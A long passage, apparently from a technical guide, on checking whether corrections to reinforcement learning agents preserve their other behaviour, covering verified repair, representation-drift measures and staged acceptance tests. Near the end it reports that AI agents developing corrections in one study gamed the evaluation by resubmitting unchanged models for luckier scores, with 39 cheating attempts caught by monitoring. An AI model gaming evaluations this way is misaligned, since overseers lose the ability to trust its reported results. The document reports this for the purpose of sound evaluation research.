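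Simulated annealing without protection repaired just as many regions for the vehicle, but 9 verified regions no longer passed. For Mountain Car, it repaired 36.1% of the failing regions, and 29 verified regions no longer passed. Protection therefore did not change the number of regions repaired for the vehicle, but reduced it by about a third for Mountain Car.

The nine regions in the vehicle task that Lu and colleagues call broken may still behave correctly, even though they can no longer be verified. The 166 regions that fail after the unprotected repair are exactly those of the original 896 that it didn't fix, so sampling found no failure in the nine. In Mountain Car, 29 regions that had not been failing now fail. At most 11 of these were unresolved before, so at least 18 verified regions broke.

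### Proved regions and sampled regions

A region counts as repaired if all 100 of its sampled starts succeed, but this does not prove that every start in the region will. The vehicle had 32 more verified regions after the protected repair than before, so at most 32 of its 730 repaired regions are verified. For Mountain Car, the counts imply that at least 102 of the 123 repaired regions are verified. Mountain Car's headline percentage is smaller than the vehicle's, but the evidence for it is much stronger.

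The search used the samples to choose the new weights, so they don't even show that a region's failure rate is at most about 3%, as 100 fresh starts could.

The guarantee does not cover unresolved regions, where the original controller had shown no failures but had not been proved safe. Of the 523 Mountain Car regions that originally failed, 400 still failed after the protected repair, but the total number of failing regions was 410. No verified region had been lost, so the repair must have caused failures in ten of the 11 unresolved regions.

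Developers can reduce this risk by adding the sampled starts from unresolved regions to the protected list, since Lu and colleagues' method works with any rule for choosing what to protect. This wouldn't prove anything about those regions, but it would stop the search from accepting changes that visibly break them.

### Preserving success but not the way of achieving it

A region stays verified as long as the robustness score doesn't fall below zero. A vehicle that used to stay 8 metres inside the limits could now pass 10 centimetres from one, and its region would still count as preserved. It could also turn much more sharply, since the requirement covers only distance. If how the agent succeeds matters, developers have to write that into the requirement, for example as a minimum margin or a limit on turning.

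Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2020), in *Runtime-Safety-Guided Policy Repair*, try to keep the behaviour itself close to the original. They pair the learned policy with a safety controller, which predicts several steps ahead and takes over if the policy's action would make an accident unavoidable. The repair trains the policy on the safe trajectories that the original policy was most likely to produce. If the safety controller stops intervening, developers can be more confident that the policy is safe, but this confidence comes from sampled runs.

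### When the judge of safety is also learned

Counterexample-guided repair alternates between searching for starting states from which an agent fails and changing the agent to remove every failure found so far. It stops when the search finds no more. Boetius and Leue (2024), in *Counterexample-Guided Repair of Reinforcement Learning Systems Using Safety Critics*, explain that if the search finds a failure whenever one exists, the agent behaves safely from every starting state once the loop ends. The repair then can't have made any previously safe starting state unsafe. However, the loop may never end, and if the search can miss failures, it may end while some remain.

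Running whole episodes to check every small weight change would be slow. Boetius and Leue therefore propose a safety critic, a network that predicts the smallest safety margin in the rest of an episode. Developers adjust the agent until the critic predicts no violation from any starting state known to lead to failure.

If the critic wrongly rates a failing start as safe, the repair gets no signal to change the agent there. The method therefore retrains the critic to recognise the known failures, adjusts the agent and simulates those starts again, repeating this until none fails. The critic also has to keep training on old unsafe episodes. Otherwise it could start rating the agent's original behaviour as safe, and the agent could return to its original weights. A wrong critic can stall the repair, but it can't make an unsafe agent pass, because the method checks the agent by simulation and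 a new search.

Boetius and Leue report no experiments. Their method preserves safety rather than success, so an agent could stop succeeding from some starting states if its average return stayed high. They call a search "sound" if every failure it reports is real and "complete" if it finds a failure in every unsafe agent. Lu and colleagues use these terms differently.

### Repair by reachability analysis

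In *Neural Network Repair with Reachability Analysis*, Yang, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2021) calculate exactly which inputs make a network choose a forbidden action. They tested their method on agents trained by reinforcement learning to land a simulated rocket. When the rocket tilts to one side, the agent must counter the tilt with its main engine or side thrusters. To repair an agent, they start new training episodes at the corners of the unsafe input regions, penalise forbidden actions and mix in old experience, continuing until no unsafe region remains.

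All 15 repairs succeeded, and average reward changed by between −16.5% and +8.8%. During repair, however, fixing the response to a tilt in one direction sometimes broke the response to a tilt in the other. Yang and colleagues suggest this happened because the two requirements cover neighbouring states that need different actions, much like the edges of gaps and lava pools. They also repaired 11 aircraft collision-avoidance networks, which had learned from examples rather than reward. The requirements for these networks covered widely separated situations, and no repair broke another requirement.

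These proofs cover single actions, so an agent that always counters a tilt may still miss the landing site. Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, extend the idea to whole episodes. Their controllers divide the possible states into small cells and take one fixed action in each. Their method, ReachECO, works as follows:

1. It follows boxes of states forward until one might reach an unsafe state.
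2. It works backwards to find a step at which different actions would avoid the danger.
3. A solver chooses new actions for the affected cells that fit with the other repairs, preferring ones close to the original.
4. The method repeats the analysis from the earliest step that the change could affect.

Actions outside the changed cells stay exactly the same. The analysis still needs repeating, because a new action can lead the agent into cells it rarely visited before.

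On a car-following task, ReachECO proved that all five repaired controllers would never hit the car ahead. With prior knowledge of which states make a crash unavoidable, it changed about 8% of the cells. Fine-tuning the same type of controller until it passed verification changed 97% of the cells, even though the training data included safe behaviour from the original. The proof doesn't cover reward, so the researchers measured it separately. With the version of ReachECO that lacks this prior knowledge, average reward rose from 2,434 to 3,861.

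In another driving task, the original controller had no failures in 1,000 episodes, but the verifier found a possible one after three steps. Changing 39 cells was enough to get a proof. Kresse and colleagues can't tell whether the verifier had found a rare real failure or had used a box that was too large.

### Larger networks and agents that act from images

All these controllers act on a few numbers, such as position and speed, and Kresse and colleagues call scaling to more dimensions the most important remaining challenge. Yang and colleagues' exact calculation can split the inputs into as many as 2ⁿ pieces for a network with n ReLU neurons, which output zero for any negative input. The rocket agent had 100 of these neurons, so the worst case is about 10³⁰ pieces, although the repairs took less than an hour. *Repairing Neural Networks for Safety in Robotic Systems using Predictive Models*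 (2024) notes that existing provable repairs work only on networks made of linear pieces and can enforce only explicit limits on their outputs.

Long episodes are also difficult to verify. According to *Vancomycert* (2026), verifiers that follow a controller and its environment together are limited to a fixed number of steps because their approximation errors build up. ReachECO avoided this limit in the car-following task by showing that the boxes stop spreading. Once every state reachable at the next step lies inside the current boxes, all later states do too.

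Tools for checking a network in isolation can handle larger and more varied designs. α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 contest, supports image-processing networks and transformers, the design behind language models. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) explains how to use it to prove that a controller is safe and stable in its environment, and claims that it scales much better in practice. But Ladner and colleagues still describe neural network verification as an open problem.

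A typical contest task is to prove that a network classifies one picture correctly even if every pixel changes slightly. Testers could similarly prove that an agent that plays from the screen still jumps when shown a stored image of a lava edge. This proof would cover only that image and slight variations of it. The same edge against a different background would need another proof, because the pixels would change by far more than the first proof allows. To prove something about a whole episode, the verifier would also need a model of how the game draws every state the agent might reach.

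Verification is easier if a robot first converts its camera images into estimates of position and speed. Developers can then try to verify the controller for every estimation error up to a stated size. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) addresses this kind of uncertainty. Such a proof holds only while the real errors stay within the stated size, which developers would have to check by testing the estimator on new images.

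## Reading changes inside the network as a warning

Tests, searches and proofs check only a corrected agent's behaviour. But a correction can also change the network in ways that don't affect behaviour yet. To find these changes, testers can record the network's activations on the same inputs before and after the correction. The difference between the two sets of activations is called representation drift.

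Measuring drift takes little computation. Running a network on 10,000 stored states takes about as much as choosing the actions for 50 episodes of 200 steps. However, drift is weak evidence of damage, because a network can change a lot internally without behaving any worse.

### Damage that stays hidden until the next update

The early layers of a network turn each state into a list of activations, and the later layers use that list to choose an action. If two states produce the same list, the agent has to treat them alike. This is harmless if the same action suits both.

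*Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025) gives a small example of how this can go wrong. From its starting state, an agent usually moves to a common state, but with a small probability ε it moves to a rare one. Its network represents the two states identically. The agent almost always takes a safe action in both, so they seem about equally good and it has no reason to learn to tell them apart. A second action earns 2 points in the common state but loses 2/ε points in the rare one.

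Suppose ε is 1% and the agent tries the second action once in 1,000 times. It will gain 2 points in about one episode in 1,000 and lose 200 points in about one in 100,000. Limited experience will therefore make the second action look good. If an update makes the agent always take it, this is right in the common state, but the agent now takes it in the rare state too. The average reward from the second action is then

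$$(1-\varepsilon)\times 2-\varepsilon\times\frac{2}{\varepsilon}=-2\varepsilon,$$

or −0.02 points per episode. The agent does worse than before the update, although it could have gained the 2 points safely if its network had kept the two states apart.

This example is about ordinary training, but a correction could create the same hidden danger. Suppose a correction makes the platform agent's network represent the edges of gaps and lava pools identically, at a time when the same jump clears both. The agent passes every behavioural test. Its developers then teach it to jump later at gaps, but it also jumps later at lava and falls in. They would probably blame the second correction, although the first one created the danger.

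Delgrange and colleagues reduce the risk by limiting each update. The new probability of every action must be between 2 − C and C times the old one, where C is between 1 and 2. If C is 1.5, one update could raise the probability of the second action from 0.1% to at most 0.15%. They also train the network to predict rewards and next states, which helps keep states with different values apart. But they point out that a region the agent rarely visits has almost no effect on the average prediction error. The network can therefore have a low training error and still represent rare states badly.

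### Measuring drift on fixed inputs

To measure drift, testers save n states and run both networks on them without letting either agent act. They record one layer's activations in two tables, X for the original agent and Y for the corrected one, with a row for each state and a column for each neuron.

The simplest measure is the average relative distance between matching rows:

$$\text{activation distance}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\|y_i-x_i\|}{\|x_i\|}.$$

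Testers can also look at the distance for each state, which might show that activations changed much more at lava edges than on flat ground. But the distance doesn't show whether later layers use what changed. It is also meaningless for an agent retrained from scratch, because neurons in the same position in the two networks then have no particular relation to each other.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA), which *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) proposed for comparing networks, avoids this problem. Testers subtract each column's average from that column and then compute

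$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F},$$

where ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. In effect, CKA measures how similar each pair of states looks to one network, does the same for the other network, and compares the results. A value of 1 means that the two sets of activations match after rotation and rescaling, and 0 means that they have nothing in common. As *No Free Efficiency* (2026) notes, a high value shows similar geometry, not that two layers do the same thing.

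CKA can easily miss a merger of two kinds of state if one of them is rare. Suppose half of the stored states are at an edge, and the layer has one neuron that is on at every edge and another that is on only at lava edges. A correction switches the lava neuron off permanently, so lava edges and gap edges now produce the same activations in the layer. If lava edges make up 25% of the stored states, CKA is 0.87. If they make up 1%, it is 0.999, which looks like almost no change.

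A more direct check is to average the activations over lava edges and over gap edges, and measure the distance between the two averages. In this example, this distance falls to zero after the correction, no matter how rare lava is.

CKA also needs many inputs. In tests on image models, *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) found that the usual version became stable with about 10,000 images. If the activations don't fit in memory, testers can use a version from *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020) that processes them in batches. *Deconstructing deep active inference* (2023) used CKA to compare other agents with a DQN agent, and notes that it can underestimate the similarity of layers of different types. A correction usually keeps the network's design, so this limitation matters less there.

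A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts a chosen feature of the task from the network's activations, such as whether there is lava beyond the edge. Testers train a probe on the original agent's activations and try it on the corrected agent's. If it fails, they train a new probe on the corrected agent's activations. If the new probe works, the network still has the information but represents it differently, and the later layers may no longer use it correctly. If the new probe fails too, the information may be gone. Probes can't detect changes to features that testers didn't think to choose, and a successful probe doesn't show that the agent uses the information.

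A sparse autoencoder can find features without a list. It is a second network that rewrites each set of activations x as a set of features, most of them at or near zero, and then tries to rebuild x from them. Das, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Multirobot Behavior via Closed-Loop Affine Activation Editing*, train one by minimising

$$\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\|x-D(E(x))\|^2+\lambda\|E(x)\|_1\Big],$$

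where E computes the features and D rebuilds the activations. The first term penalises errors in rebuilding x, and the second penalises using many features at once.

To measure drift, testers can train the autoencoder on the original agent and see which features become stronger or weaker in the corrected one. Das and colleagues' method for choosing features to edit could also help testers choose which to monitor. They split their recorded runs into groups and, in each group, measure how strongly each feature correlates with a behaviour such as speed. A feature's score is its average correlation, ignoring sign, minus the standard deviation across groups, so features that correlate consistently with the behaviour rank highest.

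The autoencoder misses anything it can't reconstruct, including new kinds of activation that the correction created. Testers should therefore also check whether it reconstructs the corrected agent's activations less accurately than the original agent's.

### Drift without damage

A network can change inside and still act as before. If developers double all the activations in one layer and halve the weights applied to them, every action stays the same. The activation distance is then 1, meaning the average activation has changed by an amount equal to its original size. This change doesn't affect CKA, but other harmless changes can reduce CKA almost to zero.

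*Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* (Davari, Horoi and colleagues, 2022) proved that moving the activations for a single input far enough makes CKA drop sharply, even if the activations for thousands of other inputs stay the same. If the move is at right angles to the next layer's weights, it has no effect on that layer's output.

They also tested this on a network that sorts photographs into ten classes. They took its activations for 10,000 images and shifted some of them in a direction that didn't take them across the boundaries between classes. CKA quickly fell to zero, although the same simple classifier could sort both the original and the shifted activations with more than 90% accuracy.

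In another experiment, they retrained a network to keep its outputs while changing the CKA between its own layers. The original network classified 85.9% of the images correctly. Its accuracy was 85.5% after they made all the layers look as similar as possible, and 85.4% after they made them look as different as possible. They also made charts of the CKA values resemble a Christmas tree and a goblin, with little loss of accuracy. The experiment shows that CKA can change enormously while overall performance hardly changes. It doesn't prove that behaviour stayed the same, because two networks with similar accuracy can be wrong about different images.

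Davari and colleagues say they don't mean to discredit CKA, and some of these changes may not occur in many applications. They advise particular caution when nobody knows how a model was produced, and recommend using several measures together. Developers don't design ordinary corrections to manipulate CKA. But if they train a correction with a penalty on drift, low drift afterwards partly reflects the penalty and is weaker evidence that the behaviour survived.

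### Damage without much drift

CKA can also stay high when a network loses something important. In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) gradually deleted the lowest-variance directions from the activations of the language model BERT. They counted a change as detectable if it exceeded the usual difference between two networks trained from different random seeds.

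CKA didn't detect the deletions until 97% of the directions were gone. By then, the accuracy of a probe that classified sentences as positive or negative had fallen from 80% to 63%, where guessing would give 50%. CKA depends mostly on the directions with the largest variation, so it barely changes when directions with less variation are lost, even though the network may need them.

Another measure, the Procrustes distance, did somewhat better. It rotates one set of activations to fit the other as closely as possible and measures what is left:

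$$\min_R\|Y-XR\|_F^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad R^\top R=I.$$

It detected the change after about 85% of the directions were gone, when probe accuracy was 70%. A third measure, PWCCA, detected it at about 55%, when accuracy was 75%. But it also reacted strongly to harmless differences. The PWCCA distance between the same layer in two networks that differed only in random seed was larger than the distance between any two layers compared within one network.

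Ding and colleagues then tested how well each measure tracked differences in performance across many models. They compared every model with the best-performing one and calculated a rank correlation, where 1 would mean that larger internal differences always went with larger differences in performance, and 0 would mean no relation.

| What differed between the models | Performance measured | CKA | Procrustes |
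|---|---|---:|---:|
| Random seed and layer | Probe for positive or negative sentences | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Random seed and deleted directions | Same probe | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| Random seed in fine-tuning | Accuracy on misleading sentences | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| Random seeds in original training and fine-tuning | Accuracy on sentences with antonyms | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Same | Accuracy on sentences with numbers | 0.12 | 0.07 |

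The third row is the most relevant to corrections. It covers 100 copies of one model, fine-tuned the same way with different seeds. The copies did about equally well on ordinary sentences, but their accuracy on misleading ones ranged from zero to nearly 60%. Ding and colleagues recorded activations only on ordinary sentences, yet the internal differences still gave some warning of the failures on misleading ones. This result is the best reason to think drift might reveal damage that ordinary tests miss.

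The last two rows are much less encouraging. Ding and colleagues also had the advantage of choosing the reference model after measuring every model's performance. Testers of a correction have to use the original agent as the reference, whether or not it is the best.

*ReSi* (2024), a later benchmark for similarity measures, continues this kind of testing. It checks whether differences in activations match differences in the models' outputs. It also builds groups of models that should be similar within each group and different between groups, then checks whether each measure can tell the groups apart.

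### Editing the activations of flying robots

Das and colleagues compared two ways of changing a reward-trained policy: editing its activations and fine-tuning it. The policy flies eight simulated four-rotor drones past obstacles to their goals. The researchers wanted the drones to fly in two square formations of four without losing the ability to navigate.

Their method, CLAE, edits the policy's activations without changing its weights. At each step, a sparse autoencoder turns one layer's activations into features. A second learner then changes a few chosen features by multiplying each by m and adding c, and the policy continues from the edited activations. Since m and c depend on the current situation, the edit near an obstacle can differ from the edit in open space. The researchers tested every version in 1,000 simulated environments.

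| Policy | Formation error | Episodes without collision | Robots reaching goal safely |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Original | 0.280 | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| Autoencoder inserted, no edit | 0.284 | 99.1% | 99.0% |
| Fine-tuned | 0.199 | 93.5% | 89.0% |
| CLAE | 0.086 | 98.5% | 99.4% |
| CLAE with addition only | 0.096 | 76.4% | 81.4% |
| CLAE editing all activations directly | 0.797 | 66.6% | 12.7% |

With the same reward and the same amount of simulated experience, fine-tuning improved the formation less than CLAE did and caused more collisions. But the fine-tuned policy got worse as training went on, so an earlier saved version might have compared better. CLAE's advantage also depends on the details of the edit. With addition only, the robots held the formation almost as well, but about one episode in four included a collision. In a camera-avoidance task, 54% of episodes with the addition-only version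 included a collision, compared with 3.5% for the full method.

Knowing where a network changed is not enough to tell whether its other behaviour survived. The full method and the addition-only version edit features in the same layer and have similar effects on the target, but one does far more damage. Das and colleagues didn't report how far each edit moved the activations, so we can't tell from their results whether the more harmful edit also caused more drift.

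### Development that the policy doesn't show

An agent can also keep changing internally after its behaviour has settled. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) suggested that researchers could detect such changes. In *Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents with Susceptibilities*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) then tried to detect them in a simulated mouse that looks for cheese on an 11-by-11 grid. During training, the cheese was most often in the top-left corner.

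The agents typically learned in three phases. At first, the mouse moved up or left at random, regardless of where the cheese was. Then it always headed for the top-left corner, passing through the cheese if it could do so on the way. Finally, it went straight to the cheese.

A susceptibility measures how strongly one part of the network depends on one starting state. The technique comes from work on small language models, including *Structural Inference* (2025). For the mouse, Elliott and colleagues sample many networks with weights w close to the trained agent's weights w\*. They measure each network's regret G(w), its shortfall from the best possible return. For a part C of the network and a starting state s, the susceptibility is

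$$\chi_C(s)=-\mathrm{Cov}\big(\Delta_C(w),\;G_s(w)-G(w)\big).$$

Δ_C(w) is the change in regret when only the weights in C differ from w\*, and G_s(w) is the regret when every episode starts in s. A positive value means that training more often from s would make that part of the network more complex.

In the third phase, the mouse's behaviour stayed almost the same, but the spread of the susceptibilities shrank to about a fifth of its earlier size. At the start of the phase, the network seemed to handle two groups of starting states differently, and this difference gradually faded. Elliott and colleagues interpret the change as the network finding a simpler way to produce the same behaviour. If they are right, the network drifted substantially without any damage.

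Susceptibilities also gave an early sign of later behaviour. In the first phase, when the mouse still ignored the cheese, a few starting states stood out from similar ones in their susceptibilities. When the researchers trained new agents without those states, 67% reached the third phase, compared with 91% of ordinary agents. When they instead removed a matching set of states that hadn't stood out, 89% reached it. The susceptibilities had therefore identified states that mattered for what the agent learned next, but the experiment didn't test for damage from a correction.

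Other results show that the measure misses things. In a version where the cheese was equally likely to be anywhere, Elliott and colleagues used susceptibilities to find directions that the network seemed to treat specially, such as having the cheese to the mouse's left. They edited the network's activations as if the cheese were on the opposite side, and measured how strong the edit had to be before the mouse turned away from the real cheese. The edit usually had to be stronger for the special directions.

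By the end of training, the measure detected special directions in only 2 of 97 agents, compared with 80 of 101 earlier. But the directions it had detected earlier remained harder to steer, so the difference inside the network was still there. A tester who relied on susceptibilities alone would have wrongly concluded that the difference had disappeared.

The experiments also used a very small environment where the researchers could calculate regret exactly. In a larger one, they would have to estimate regret from many episodes for every sampled network. That would remove the main advantage of measuring drift, which is that it takes little computation.

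### Finding out whether drift predicts damage

Testers can validate a drift measure by making many corrections and checking whether those with more drift also do more damage. The procedure of Ding and colleagues is a good starting point, with some changes for agents:

1. Train several original agents and make perhaps 200 corrections to them, with different methods, targets, strengths and random seeds. Include random edits and harmless extra training.
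2. Record the size of each weight change and measure drift on a fixed set of states. Write down a predicted ranking of the corrections from least to most harmful.
3. Run every original and corrected agent on all the controls and measure how much performance each control lost, allowing for the losses that appear when the original agent is simply run again.
4. Check whether drift predicts the losses in corrections that played no part in choosing the drift measure.

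The last step needs a comparison with simpler predictors. Large edits tend to cause both more drift and more damage, so the two could be correlated even if drift adds no information. Testers can fit

$$\text{damage}_k=a+b\log\|\Delta\theta_k\|+c\,\text{drift}_k$$

to some of the corrections, where ‖Δθ_k‖ is the size of weight change k, and predict the damage from the others. They then repeat this without the drift term. If the predictions are no better with it, measuring drift is pointless. The test corrections should come from original agents that weren't used for fitting, because corrections to the same agent may share its particular weaknesses. Activation steering needs a separate comparison based on the size of the activation edit.

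The size of an edit alone is probably a poor predictor of damage, since a random edit of the same size did much less harm to the target skill in the robot audit. Action divergence is a stronger alternative to drift. It takes no more computation, and it tracked how much models forgot in the work by Shenfeld and colleagues. If it predicts damage as well as drift does, there is little reason to look inside the network for damage that is already present.

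Drift could still help find hidden damage, which action divergence can't detect because the agent's actions haven't changed yet. To test this, researchers could give every corrected agent the same second correction, such as training it to jump later at gaps, and measure the resulting damage. If drift after the first correction predicts damage after the second, it provides a warning that behavioural tests can't.

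About 85 independent corrections would give an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3. Showing that drift is a better predictor than another measure would take more corrections, especially if the two usually give similar predictions.

It is unclear whether anyone has run this test on corrected reinforcement learning agents. Ding and colleagues used language and image models, Das and colleagues measured damage but not drift, and Elliott and colleagues studied how agents develop during training rather than after a correction. Until someone runs it, drift is best used to decide where to test next. If activations change sharply at lava edges, or lava and gap edges become hard to tell apart, testers should run more episodes there, but low drift is not a reason to run fewer.

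## Deciding whether to accept the correction

The tests described so far can give conflicting evidence on whether the corrected agent should replace the original. To avoid choosing criteria that suit the results, testers can put the checks in order and write down in advance which result ends the process.

### Running the cheapest checks first

Testers should start with the checks that need the fewest episodes, so that they can reject a bad correction before running the larger ones. They first confirm that the correction fixed the target. If it didn't, they stop and restore the original agent, because damage from a failed correction left in place can carry over into the next attempt. If it did, they check the controls, the broken episodes, the tail and the held-out levels, and finish with a directed search.

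Developers can repeat the first four checks on every version of a correction. They should save the held-out levels and the final search for one finished version.

A check should stop the process whenever the data can't rule out a loss larger than the limit. Testers may then run more episodes, but only if their plan allowed for it. *Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2020) proposes a similar order for self-driving cars, in which testers first apply scoring rules to each scenario and then run risk-based tests that compare the likelihood and severity of failures with criteria for tolerable risk.

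### An invented correction that fails the last check

All the numbers in this example are invented. The platform game gives 10 points for reaching the exit, 0 for falling into a gap or getting stuck, and −20 for landing in lava. One level in ten contains lava. Developers have fine-tuned the agent to jump earlier at wide gaps. In the table, "at most", "at worst" and "at least" refer to one-sided 95% confidence bounds.

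| Check | Episodes | Limit set in advance | Result |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Target | 600 | Agent clears at least 85% of wide gaps | Rose from 40% to 92% |
| Ten controls | 10,000 | No control loses more than 3 points | Worst control lost 1 point, at most 2.1 |
| Broken episodes | 12,000 | At most 1 point more than in a rerun of the original | 0.3 points more, at most 0.7 |
| Tail on lava levels | 20,000 | CVaR at 5% falls by no more than 2 | Rose by 0.4, at worst fell by 1.2 |
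| Held-out levels | 20,000 | Success falls by no more than 0.5 points | Rose by 1.8 points, at least 1.5 |
| Directed search | 200,000 | No confirmed new hazard | One found |

Testing a correction that failed the first check would have taken 600 episodes instead of about 263,000. This correction passed five checks. In the third, which used 4,000 ordinary levels, average success rose from 95% to 97%.

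In the tail check on 10,000 lava levels, the corrected agent landed in lava 110 times instead of 100, which is a faint warning. But it fell into gaps or got stuck 150 times instead of 200. This decrease outweighed the extra lava landings, so CVaR improved.

The search then found a level where a moving platform crosses a lava pool. The testers had agreed to confirm a hazard if the corrected agent's failure rate in replays was at least 10 percentage points higher than the original's. The corrected agent landed in lava in 34 of 100 replays and the original in 3, which confirmed the hazard. Only one in 10,000 levels is of this kind, so the held-out test had included about one of them and the tail check about ten.

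To measure the damage, the testers generated 2,000 levels of this type. The original agent failed on 2% of them and the corrected agent on 32%. Over a million ordinary episodes, the correction would therefore prevent about 18,000 failures and cause about 30 extra landings in lava.

### Reject, narrow or restrict

The developers could reject the correction and keep the original agent. With these numbers, that reduces total harm only if a landing in lava is more than 600 times as bad as an ordinary failure. In the game, the agent loses only three times as many points for a landing in lava as for a fall. The ratio might exceed 600 for a robot that could injure someone. As with the harm weights described earlier, the people responsible for the agent's use should decide how much worse a landing is before the test.

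They could also narrow the correction, for example by weakening it, changing fewer weights or adding moving platforms to the protected training data. This produces a new candidate, which has to start again from the first check, with new held-out levels and a new search. Halving the strength, for instance, might bring failures on moving platforms back to 2% but leave the agent clearing only 70% of wide gaps, which would fail the target check.

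The remaining choice is to accept the correction but restrict its use. The game could run the original agent on levels with a moving platform over lava and the corrected agent everywhere else. That requires a reliable way to recognise these levels before the agent starts. If the detector missed 5% of them, the failure rate there would be 3.5%, compared with 2% for the original agent and 32% for the corrected one. Switching agents halfway through a level would be riskier, because the original agent might take over in a state it had never visited. If the game later adds new kinds of platform, the developers have to test the restriction again.

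### Limits that come from the acceptable loss

Each limit should reflect how much harm a drop in performance would do. For the controls, that limit is the non-inferiority margin described earlier. For the target, testers can use the smallest improvement that would make the correction worth deploying. The plan should also name the person who decides what to do if a check fails.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) instead used a limit that depended on the size of the test. They had AI agents develop corrections for ten faults in small language models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Most of the corrections used supervised fine-tuning or training on preferred answers. Few used reinforcement learning, because each correction had only about 30 minutes on one processor.

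To check that the corrected models kept their other abilities, they tested each one on general knowledge (MMLU), school mathematics (GSM8K) and following precise instructions (IFEval), with 200 or 300 questions per test. They rejected a correction only if the corrected model's 95% confidence interval on one of these tests lay entirely below the original model's. General knowledge held steady or improved in eight of the ten reported corrections, and mathematics in seven. All ten corrections met this standard, even though instruction-following fell in every one, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them.

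Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the rule can miss drops of up to about 11 to 13 points, so it can rule out a collapse but not a smaller loss. Anthropic, where two of the authors work, overstates this result when its summary says the fixes came "without degrading capabilities". Any one of the ten drops could be noise, but if scores were equally likely to rise or fall, all ten would fall only about once in a thousand times. The ten results share the same questions and some of the same models, so ten drops by chance are more likely than that, but the pattern still suggests a real loss.

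The rule also rewards small tests, because with 50 questions instead of 200, it would pass drops about twice as large. A non-inferiority margin encourages larger tests, because a developer who tests too little can't pass.

### When the winner comes from many candidates

As with the held-out levels, the best of many versions may have scored well only by luck. Luck can also lead developers to accept a harmful correction. Suppose they try 20 corrections, each of which harms one control by more than its margin. Each has up to a 5% chance of passing that control by luck. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is up to 64%.

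Chen and colleagues had AI agents try roughly 150 corrections for each fault, and they warn that the best score is therefore biased upwards. If 150 equally good candidates had independent errors, the one with the best score would look about 2.6 standard errors better than it was. Some agents exploited this by resubmitting an unchanged model in the hope of a luckier score. Monitoring caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and 26 of those 39 were resubmissions of this kind.

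To limit the bias, the researchers used each test for a different purpose. The agents improved their scores on three to five benchmarks per fault. The researchers then used a hidden benchmark to choose among the leading corrections, and audited the chosen one with Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents situations to provoke bad behaviour in another. They did not use the audit results to select corrections. However, they tested every candidate on the same questions about knowledge, mathematics and instructions, so selection could still favour corrections that happened to do well on them.

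Searching for the highest score under a limit also tends to produce a winner right at the limit. In a larger experiment, twelve AI agents spent a week correcting ten faults at once in a model with 32 billion parameters. A correction failed if it made the model refuse harmless requests measurably more often. This rule eliminated 69 of the 73 rejected candidates, including one with a safety score of 48.02. The best candidate that passed scored 21.61.

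On a refusal scale from 1 to 10, the original model averaged 1.011 and the limit was 1.024. The winning model averaged 1.047, with a 95% interval from 1.024 to 1.071. It passed because the bottom of its interval was at the limit, but it probably refuses slightly more than the original. Even so, without the refusal check, the search would have chosen a model that looked much safer partly because it refused more.

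The usual remedy is to test the winner once on new data. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) points to data-science competitions, where organisers rank entries on one test set and then score the best on another that nobody has used. The second scores often show that entrants had overfitted to the first set. When new data is scarce, *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) describes an algorithm for reusing a held-out set many times with a guarantee against overfitting. If the agent's levels come from a generator, drawing new seeds is simpler.

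### Old failures and unused tests

Developers should now add the moving platform to a regression suite, a permanent collection of tests that they run after every change. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends building such suites from failures that users report, and suggests that 20 to 50 simple tasks are enough to start. Tasks that were once difficult for an agent can be added when it solves them reliably. The suite should include cases where a behaviour is wrong as well as cases where it is right. The game's tests need both moving platforms and ordinary wide gaps, or developers may teach the agent to jump late everywhere.

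Anthropic expects agents to pass nearly 100% of a regression suite. But even an agent with a 99% chance of passing each of 200 independent tests will pass them all only 13% of the time, so testers should rerun failed tests just as they rerun broken episodes.

As developers keep adjusting the agent until it passes the suite, passing becomes weaker evidence about failures nobody has found yet. The defended Go programs, for example, beat their old opponents but still lost to new ones. Testers therefore need to hold back some tests. After finding the moving platform, they could generate 200 variations, put 100 in the suite and keep the others hidden until the final check. After using a hidden set to make a decision, they can add it to the suite and generate another.

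### Small losses that add up

An agent can pass every comparison with its predecessor and still get steadily worse. Suppose developers allow each correction to lower the success rate on lava levels by up to 2 percentage points, and six corrections in a row each lower it by 1.5. Every correction is within the limit, but the success rate falls from 99% to 90%.

Medical researchers call this biocreep. Beryl and Vach (2011), in *Is there a danger of “biocreep” with non-inferiority trials?*, describe how a slightly worse treatment can become the standard for the next trial, so that effectiveness declines over time. *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* gives an example in which four successive treatments are 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% less effective than the original standard. *A victim of its own progress*, which discusses migraine prevention drugs, recommends basing margins at least partly on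 the reference drug's placebo-controlled trials.

Testers can compare each new agent with both the last accepted agent and the first. The comparison with the last one shows what the latest correction did. The comparison with the first needs its own margin for the total loss. If that margin were 4 points in the example, the third correction would fail because it would bring the total loss to 4.5 points.

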